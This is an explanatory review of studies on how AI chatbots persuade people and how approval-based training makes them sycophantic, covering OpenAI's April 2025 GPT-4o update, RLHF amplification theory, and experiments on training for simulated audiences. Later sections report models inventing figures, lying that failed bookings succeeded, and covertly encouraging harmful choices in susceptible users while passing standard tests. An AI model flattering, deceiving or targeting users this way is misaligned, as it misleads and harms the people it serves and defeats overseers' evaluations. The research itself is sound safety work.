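### Talking to a chatbot that speaks for the other party

None of the 30 tasks involved hostility towards a social group. Researchers have tested whether chatbots can reduce such hostility, but they used chatbots designed to do so. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. They ran five studies with 3,960 people in total.

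They first measured how much people wanted to avoid talking about immigration with someone from the other party. Participants chose between three minutes of this conversation and a period of reflecting on their own death. On average, they found talking to a real person as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of this reflection, but talking to a chatbot as unpleasant as 5.1 minutes.

In the second study, 500 people talked with the chatbot for ten minutes about environmental policy. Beforehand, Democrats thought the average Republican opposed buying environmentally friendly products, when Republicans' average support was actually 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. The Republican chatbot also exaggerated the difference between the parties, scoring 3.1 on the same questions. But this was closer to the truth than what Democrats had believed, so their estimates improved. A stereotyped portrayal can apparently correct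 a cruder stereotype, although it could mislead someone who already has an accurate picture.

Participants also came to feel warmer towards the other party, by 4.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This study had no control group, so the third study compared talking with the chatbot to two other activities. Democrats who had talked with the Republican chatbot still rated Republicans coldly, at 29 out of 100, but this was much higher than the 17 from those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders.

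The fourth study measured behaviour. After five minutes with a chatbot, participants had to choose between talking to a real member of the other party and reflecting on their own death, this time for three minutes either way. Of those who had discussed immigration with the other party's chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

Most of the increase in warmth faded within a week. In the final study, with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation immediately raised warmth by 9.8 points. A week later, the difference was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.4 to 2.5. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers combined these results with a follow-up of the third study and found a small but significant effect after a week, mostly among the strongest partisans.

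Lira Luttges and colleagues think the chatbots worked mainly by contradicting stereotypes, and less by being friendly. In the second study, people whose beliefs about the other party became more accurate also tended to warm to it more. The researchers also used a language model to rate the conversations, and those with the political chatbots scored far higher for contradicting stereotypes than the control chats did. This comparison is weak evidence of what changed people's feelings, because a debate about cats and dogs could hardly contradict a stereotype about Republicans.

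### Conversations about immigrants

*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) tested whether conversations with GPT-4o could change how White Americans thought of immigrants from Latin America. Each of the 658 participants, none of Latin American origin, exchanged five rounds of messages with the model. One version argued that immigrants and other residents were all Americans together. A second argued that people could be both Latin American and American, and a third that immigrants were a separate group whose differences caused problems. A control version talked about technology.

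Both inclusive versions made participants less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with the control. They had much less effect on willingness to help. The researchers asked participants whether they would donate money or goods, give political support such as signing petitions, and leave an email address for any of three organizations that help immigrants. The only significant difference from the control was in willingness to give political support, which the version about a shared American identity raised from 3.45 to 3.85 out of 7. This result is doubtful because the overall test across the four versions was not significant. After either inclusive version, participants signed up for an average of about 0.3 of the three organizations, about the same as in the control group.

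The way Jeboda and colleagues excluded participants makes the results even less certain. They left out people who could not correctly say what the chatbot had talked about. In the shared-identity group, 65% gave the wrong answer, many because they confused the message with the one about dual identity. The researchers relaxed the rule for that group but still excluded 35% of it, compared with 2% of the control group. Those who remained may have been more attentive or more open to the message, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers also measured everything right after the conversation, so they could not tell whether any effect lasted.

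The divisive version had no significant effect on how participants saw immigrants or on their willingness to help. One reason may be that its arguments often mentioned a shared American identity too. People whose own messages most closely echoed the divisive argument were less willing to help, but they may have been less willing from the start.

The divisive version was meant to persuade everyone, whatever they already thought, so it was not a direct test of confirmation. But it did confirm the view of participants who already saw immigrants as outsiders. Conservatives were more likely to hold that view, and the researchers found no sign that this version affected them more than it affected liberals. However, only 178 people in the analysis had talked with it, so the study could easily have missed such a difference.

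## The April 2025 ChatGPT update and how training on approval amplifies agreement

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In two published accounts, the company linked the problem to training on users' approval, including their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

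OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

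OpenAI trains its updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with other changes, including the use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

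This is the company's early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Neither account compares the model with one trained without the new signal, so we cannot tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

Memory's role is also uncertain. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect when they tested 14 models with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

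OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on the company's standard test questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive reactions from users. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because, if users like agreement, a test of their approval will record more sycophancy as an improvement.

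The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, gives engagement a larger role. A version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users returned more often, although the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. That warning partly conflicts with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the investigation is right, OpenAI released a model shaped partly by user approval, and did so partly because it increased engagement.

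OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and give long-term user satisfaction more weight in training. The last change would help only if people eventually notice when flattery has misled them.

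### What raters had been rewarding

Researchers had described the risk 18 months earlier. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which paid raters had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic they were and whether they matched the user's views. The researchers estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the other features were equal.

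Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. They wrote messages stating 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that agreed with them to two kinds of correction, one that only said the claim was wrong and one that also explained why. The agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts, so they were unusually persuasive. The reward model scored them above the unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the most plausible misconceptions it preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Human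 raters, who could not look anything up, also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably for the more plausible misconceptions.

The researchers found that optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked it. But when they used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the poem mistakes became less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

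Some of this preference may be for answers that rightly agreed with the user. To check, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared correct and incorrect claims in three sets of human preferences: the Anthropic dataset; votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from different models; and Community Alignment, which came from raters in five countries. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

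| User's claim | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Wrong claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement therefore comes from cases where agreeing was right. A reward model could still learn from these cases to score agreement highly in general, including when the user is wrong. In Chatbot Arena, users also strongly favoured agreement with wrong claims about morals and relationships, subjects on which people often ask a chatbot to take their side.

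### How training turns a reward into a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimizing a reward makes a trait more common. Their version of RLHF balances increasing the reward against keeping the model close to where it started. A higher optimization pressure, β, allows the model to move further from that starting point to increase the reward.

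The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward:

New probability = starting probability × exp(βr) / Z

Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose Ben tells a chatbot that he thinks muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, which is false. The starting model agrees with him half the time and corrects him half the time. Each agreeing answer earns a reward of 1 and each correction earns 0. With β = 1, an agreeing answer has a weight of e, or about 2.72, and a correction has a weight of 1. The share of agreeing answers becomes:

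(0.5 × 2.72) / (0.5 × 2.72 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 73%

With β = 2, it would be 88%.

The main theorem covers any measurable trait and any pattern of rewards:

Change in the trait = Cov(trait, exp(βr)) / Z

The trait becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that, among the starting model's answers, those with the trait tend to have above-average weights. The proof does not depend on the trait, so the theorem applies equally to agreement, prejudice and long-windedness.

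Training can thus turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a model's strong tendency to agree. Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 56% of the time, close to the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature. A standard reward model would then score the agreeing answer 0.24 higher. If the model initially agrees 50% of the time, training with β = 1 raises that to 56%, the same as the raters' preference. Training with β = 5 raises it to 77%, and β = 10 to 92%. Real training only approximates this solution, and a reward for truthfulness could offset some of the effect.

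The theorem also suggests how the April update could have gone wrong even if no single signal was bad. Suppose OpenAI's primary signal scored agreeing with a false belief 0.5 lower than correcting it, and the thumbs ratings scored agreeing 1 higher. If the thumbs ratings had 20% of the total weight, agreeing would score 0.2 lower overall, and training would make it rarer. If they had 40%, agreeing would score 0.1 higher, and training would make it more common. These numbers are invented, but the example fits OpenAI's explanation that the primary signal had been limiting sycophancy until other changes weakened its influence.

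### Rare answers and rare rewards

When β is small, whether agreement increases depends only on whether agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. When β is large, the highest scores matter much more, because exp(βr) grows quickly with r.

The table applies the formula to three invented cases. The first is Ben and the muscle. In the second, agreement still scores 1 point higher than correction, but the starting model agrees only 1% of the time. In the third, the starting model agrees 50% of the time and every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 19 in 20 score 0, but one in 20 is charming enough to score 5.

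| β | Common agreement, reward 1 higher | Rare agreement, reward 1 higher | Common agreement, occasional very high reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 1.3% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 75% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 99% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% | over 99% |

In the third case, agreeing answers score only 0.25 on average, far below the corrections. Weak training reduces agreement slightly, but stronger training makes the model agree most of the time because it increasingly copies the few charming answers that score highly. A developer who checked only the average reward would expect stronger training to reduce agreement further. The same effect can favour honesty if the rare high scores go to excellent corrections.

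The second case shows why a trait that is rare in the starting model grows little at first. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the trait's starting share. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1%. If a model almost always gives the right answer, whatever the user believes, training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. Stronger pressure can still make a rare trait common, and with β = 5 the trait in this case reaches 60%. Only a trait that starts with a probability of zero is certain not to grow.

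### How raters' bias gets into the reward

Optimization can amplify a bias only if the reward already contains it. Shapira and colleagues trace this bias to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Comparing two answers that both agree can show which is better written, but not whether agreeing is better than correcting.

For each such comparison, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average these values over all the comparisons. If the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the average reward gap. If the model is only approximately right, the gap is still positive when the average is positive and large enough compared with the error.

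Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons without creating a positive gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are:

0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.36 − 0.46 = −0.10

The few comparisons that agreeing answers lose badly outweigh the many they win narrowly, so weak training would make agreement slightly less common. The charming answers in the third case above would make it more common, because they win almost every comparison.

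Collecting opinions from both sides of an issue would not remove this bias. Raters may favour answers that agree with Anna when she writes the message and with Ben when he does. The reward model would then learn to favour whatever the user believes.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might do this. Raters may like a supportive answer even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share it and choose the answer that agrees with them. The second reason should matter most when the same person writes the message and rates the answers. The researchers therefore conjecture, but did not test, that using separate raters would produce less sycophantic models, which bears on the open question Lambert lists. If they are right, a thumbs-up button is a particularly risky source of training data, because the person pressing it is nearly always the user who stated the belief.

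The results from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, fit the conjecture for wrong claims about morals and relationships. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, raters and instructions, so this is weak support.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model to choose among N answers without further training, a method called best-of-N selection. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with their persuasion reward model.

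Shapira and colleagues show that this too reweights the starting model's answers. An answer's weight is N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than it does. With N = 10, an answer in the middle of the ranking (U = 0.5) has a weight of about 0.02, while the top answer has a weight of 10. Agreement becomes more common when answers that agree with the user have a higher average weight than those that don't.

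Picking the highest-scoring of several answers depends only on how the answers rank, not on how far apart their scores are. If half of the answers agree with the user and those always outscore corrections, the best of two will agree 75% of the time and the best of four 94% of the time. This is true whether agreement scores higher by 0.1 or by 10. In training, the size of that gap would matter a great deal.

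Best-of-N selection can also reduce agreement when N is small and increase it when N is large, because larger values of N favour the top of the ranking. In the example with the occasional very high reward, choosing the better of two answers reduces agreement from 50% to about 28%. Choosing the best of 32 raises it to about 56%, because there is a good chance that the 32 include at least one of the charming answers.

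This may help explain the mixed results for Claude 2. The researchers used the same reward model in both tests, but best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning weight answers differently. They also started with different models, and under the theorem the result depends on which answers the starting model gives.

### A penalty for agreement

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

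Corrected reward = r − λA

A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty λ that prevents training from increasing agreement:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

The penalty is zero if this is negative. In the example of Ben and the muscle, λ is ln(2.72/1) = 1, which cancels the extra reward, so agreement stays at 50%. In the case with the rare charming answers, λ would be 1.12 with β = 1, even though agreement scores lower on average.

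The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer to a given message, so it does not change which of those answers training favours, and the model can still learn to write clearly or politely. The researchers prove that, among all models that agree with the false belief no more than the starting model does, the corrected model is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. But the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing, so if the starting model agreed with Ben half the time, the corrected one still would.

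Calculating a separate penalty for every message would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that prevents an increase on average. They did not test either version. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

Measuring A may be the hardest part. During training, the developer needs to know which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. An answer can support a belief by leaving out inconvenient facts, without saying that the user is right. If the detector misses such answers, training against it could teach the model to agree in ways the detector does not catch. For political and moral opinions, it is often unclear what should count as a false belief.

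### How common reward gaps are

To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some, the user suggested an answer, and in others, the user objected to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Shapira's team generated 128 answers to each message, telling the model to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. They scored the answers with public reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

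Agreeing answers had a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of the messages. The share was similar for all the reward models, including the larger ones. Corrections scored higher on most messages, and weak training on those messages should make a model less sycophantic.

To test whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization, they then sampled answers from a different model and chose the best of N. As N increased, agreement became more common on messages with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts.

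They also compared a model before and after RLHF and found it more sycophantic afterwards. The reward gaps alone do not explain this, because most of them favoured correction. The gaps that favoured sycophancy may have been larger, or a few very high rewards may have mattered more than the averages. The RLHF model may also have learned from a reward model with different biases.

The figure of 30% to 40% is uncertain. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so reward models may have been responding to an encouraging tone rather than to agreement. In some of the test messages, the user suggests the correct answer, and in one the user asks for the model's favourite colour. If such messages counted towards the total, some of the positive gaps were harmless.

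The experiments covered only agreement with false beliefs about facts. The theorem would also apply to prejudiced answers, but the experiments did not test whether reward models score those answers higher.

### Sycophancy from other stages of training

The theorem describes how training changes a starting model, which may already be sycophantic. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models, most with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at different stages of training. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured how a user's suggestion changed the probability of each answer.

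Even models trained only to predict text shifted their answers towards a suggestion when it came before the question. A professor's suggestion influenced them more than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources but changed how much influence each had.

The chatbots' tendency to give in to objections had a different origin. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models trained only to predict text mostly kept their correct answers. The finished chatbots abandoned more than half of their lowest-confidence correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones.

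The models already had this habit after learning from example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then weakened it in one model family, Tülu 3, and strengthened it in another, OLMo 2. Preference training is therefore not the only source of sycophancy, and its effect can go in either direction, as the theorem predicts. The example answers may themselves be sycophantic, since developers often take them from existing chatbots.

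A model's certainty also did less to prevent agreement in conversation. The finished chatbots followed a user's wrong suggestion on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly when the suggestion came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came after the model had answered. Even a model that seems certain of an answer may therefore often agree with a user who objects, and training could reinforce that agreement.

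Replacing human raters with AI judges might avoid some of the raters' bias, and Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a judge's instructions can introduce a similar bias. They had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded not correcting users even when they were wrong.

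For each set of criteria, the researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that used those criteria, and compared it with a model trained on criteria for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the first group of models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%. The gap had been 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500, so it grew as training continued. Emphasizing the value made the model more sycophantic in all 20 pairs. However, the researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment shows that AI judges can pass on a preference for agreement, but not how often they do.

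### Training a model to be warm

Developers may also make a model more agreeable by training it to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then trained the models on the rewritten answers and compared them with the original models on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

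The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable, although the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0.

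The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models were about as accurate as the originals, and some did better, so the additional training alone does not explain the errors. Telling the original models to be warm, instead of training them, also made them less accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

The researchers counted validating language as part of warmth, so the rewritten answers may have directly trained the models to agree more. This does not easily explain why the models also made more mistakes when the user had stated no belief. Warmth may also go together with reluctance to contradict people in the human writing that models learn from, so training on one could strengthen the other.

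This study used example answers instead of an approval signal, so it doesn't test the theorem. But it suggests another way that training on approval could increase agreement. If users reward warmth, and the starting model's warm answers are more likely to agree with false beliefs, then such agreement will covary with the reward. Training would make it more common even if no user ever preferred a false answer to a true one.

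## Models trained to win over simulated audiences

A company or campaign can also skip ratings and train a model on whether its messages win customers, votes or likes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this with simulated audiences to see whether messages would become less honest or more inflammatory as they became more successful.

Researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign messages for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to write persuasively but stay true to the product description, biography or article.

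GPT-4o mini played all 20 characters in the audience. The model being trained wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. Every character then commented on both and chose the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like.

### Two ways to learn from an audience

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the message that lost the vote and trained the model to reproduce the winning message and the reasoning the model had written before it.

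Text feedback adds a second exercise, in which the model learns to predict what each of the 20 characters wrote about the two messages. A vote shows only which message won, but the comments may show that shoppers liked the part about battery life and disliked the boastful opening.

Training each model on 1,024 examples per task took one to two hours on a single graphics processor. Each model then wrote messages for 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and the simulated audience compared them with messages from the untrained version. The table shows how often the trained version won.

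| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Campaign messages | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media posts | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

If training had made no difference, each version would have won half the time. El and Zou report the difference from 50%, so their "7.5% engagement boost" means that the trained Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons. The characters had to choose one of two posts, so this figure doesn't show how many more likes a post would get on a real platform.

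### Invented figures and populist phrases

El and Zou had GPT-4o check the messages for five problems. The table shows how common each was before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
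| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The largest relative increase was in Qwen's disinformation, which rose by 189%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by 29%, and the two models ended up with similar rates. El and Zou report an average increase of 71% across both models and both training methods. The average change was only 0.5 percentage points, because Qwen started from a much lower rate than Llama.

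Some of the paper's best-known figures also come from different models. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The vote share gain came from Llama trained with text feedback, while the increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which improved Qwen's vote share by only 2.4 points.

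The names of the problems are broader than the definitions GPT-4o applied. It counted any number that does not appear in the source as "disinformation". In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a version of Qwen or Llama trained with text feedback wrote 80. A correct figure that a model had learned elsewhere would also count, but an invented quotation would not. "Populist rhetoric" means charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", so a faithful message about a candidate who talks this way could count. El and Zou labelled 100 messages themselves, and their labels matched GPT-4o's on 88, but this tests only whether GPT-4o applied these definitions correctly.

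Chance could explain some of the smaller changes. El and Zou repeated the GPT-4o check three times, but the variation they report does not show how much the results would change if they retrained the models. They also ran the whole experiment with a second audience, whose characters were described only by age, sex, education level, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. The instructions to the models did not mention the audience, so the untrained models should have written similar messages in both experiments. Yet disinformation appeared in 7.8% of the untrained Llama's posts in one and 5.9% in the other, a difference nearly as large as the fall after training.

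Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation increased for both models, with both training methods and both audiences. With the second audience, disinformation in campaign messages did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou suggest that populist phrases and exaggerated marketing appeal to many kinds of people, while the appeal of other tactics may depend on details found only in the fuller biographies.

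### Whether falsehood helped the models win

Invented figures can explain only part of the gain in Qwen's posts. They appeared in 4.8% of the posts. Even if all of those posts had won, rather than the half expected by chance, they would have added at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points. In Llama's sales pitches, misrepresentation could explain at most 1.3 of the 5.9 points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as a livelier style.

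Falsehood can still spread as a by-product. Under the general theorem on amplification, a trait becomes more common if messages that have it tend to score higher, even if the trait doesn't cause the higher scores. For example, vivid posts may win because they are vivid, but also contain more invented details. The fall in falsehood in Llama's posts also fits the theorem, since its more appealing posts may have contained fewer unsupported numbers.

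El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on real people. For 49 products, they paired a pitch from the untrained Llama with one from the version trained with text feedback. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. The researchers treated the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about two dozen of them, so their statistics somewhat overstate the certainty of the result.

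This is good evidence that training a model with a simulated audience can lead it to write pitches that people prefer. We can't infer that people prefer deceptive pitches, because at a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 pitches written after training would have contained a misrepresentation. El and Zou also did not test campaign messages or posts on people, and they acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalize invented claims.

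The researchers also tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. OpenAI allowed the sales and social media training but rejected the election task as unsafe. That restriction would not stop anyone from training an open model on their own computer.

### What a majority vote rewards

The characters in the main experiment came from films and included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Because GPT-4o mini played all of them, their votes probably also reflected the model's own preferences. El and Zou note that a simulated audience may favour text that resembles its own style. If GPT-4o mini avoids endorsing hostile remarks even when playing a character who might endorse them, the experiment would underestimate how much a real audience rewards such remarks.

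With text feedback, the model learned to predict every character's comments, including those of characters who were outvoted. But with both methods, the majority alone decided which message the model learned to write. If 14 of the 20 characters wanted less immigration, 6 wanted more, and all of them voted for the message closer to their own view, the message against immigration would win every time. The model would learn to write messages like it, even though 6 characters had rejected it. The model also received no information about who would read a message, so it could not tailor one to Anna or Ben.

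A majority vote can also magnify a slight preference. If each of the 20 characters independently had a 55% chance of choosing the more hostile of two messages, that message would win the majority about 67% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. A widely shared prejudice could therefore influence training more than its strength in any one person would suggest. A prejudice held by a small minority would rarely decide a vote, and messages that appealed to it would lose if they put everyone else off.

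El and Zou did not check for prejudice. Their closest evidence is one example of populist rhetoric. The untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions said he opposed "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. The new wording is more hostile to political opponents, but the experiment does not show how often this happened, or whether messages became more hostile to immigrants or religious minorities.

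Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to prejudice in *MemeEconomy*, but they did not train any models on engagement. They had ten models choose memes to post in a simulated market for upvotes. Telling the models that they needed enough upvotes to survive raised the share of harmful choices by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The harmful category included slurs and mockery of ethnicity, religion or disability, but also false claims about public figures and calls for violence, so the result does not show how much of the increase was prejudice.

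### When the reward comes from each user

A chatbot that learns from thumbs-up ratings can earn them by giving different people different answers, without each answer having to please a majority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested where this could lead in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, about five months before OpenAI's sycophantic update.

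The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the chatbot talked with many of these users, which rated the conversations. The researchers trained the chatbot towards the conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

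The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, advice on risky decisions and political questions. At first, a chatbot could raise its ratings from any of the simulated users by behaving badly, and in every setting it learned to do so within a few rounds. For example, it often claimed that a failed booking had succeeded, which the user could not check. On political questions, it inferred the user's opinion from their wording and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was. The original model already agreed with users often, and training strengthened this habit.

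Williams and colleagues then made the test for conversations about personal problems more realistic by having most users give good ratings to sound advice and only a small group reward the chatbot for supporting a harmful choice. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving the other users appropriate advice.

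The reward favours this split, as a simple example shows. Suppose the susceptible 2% of users rate harmful encouragement +1 and sound advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. Encouraging everyone would get an average rating of −0.96, and giving everyone sound advice would get +0.96. A chatbot can average +1 only by encouraging the susceptible users and giving everyone else sound advice. That raises the overall average by just 0.04 compared with giving everyone sound advice, but it moves the susceptible users' ratings from −1, the lowest possible, to +1, the highest.

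The susceptible users were easy to identify because their background information described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But the chatbot also learned to target them when the researchers distinguished the groups in other ways. Any clue that reliably separates users who reward different answers may be enough for a chatbot to learn this targeting.

A model trained on paid raters' judgments usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share on average, as Williams and colleagues point out. If 2% of users hold a particular prejudice, a majority vote would give the model little reason to support it. If users rated their own conversations instead, the model could learn to support the prejudice only when talking to people who seem to hold it. Williams and colleagues did not test prejudice against social groups, but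 the model's agreement with users on political questions suggests how this could happen.

Ordinary tests would have trouble detecting such behaviour. If a chatbot that never encouraged harm began always encouraging it with 2% of users, the overall rate would rise by only 2 percentage points. A test that did not include the relevant clues might show no change. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the chatbot trained with the 2% group scored about the same as the original.

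Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. Developers who relied on those tests could have concluded that they had fixed the problem. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking.

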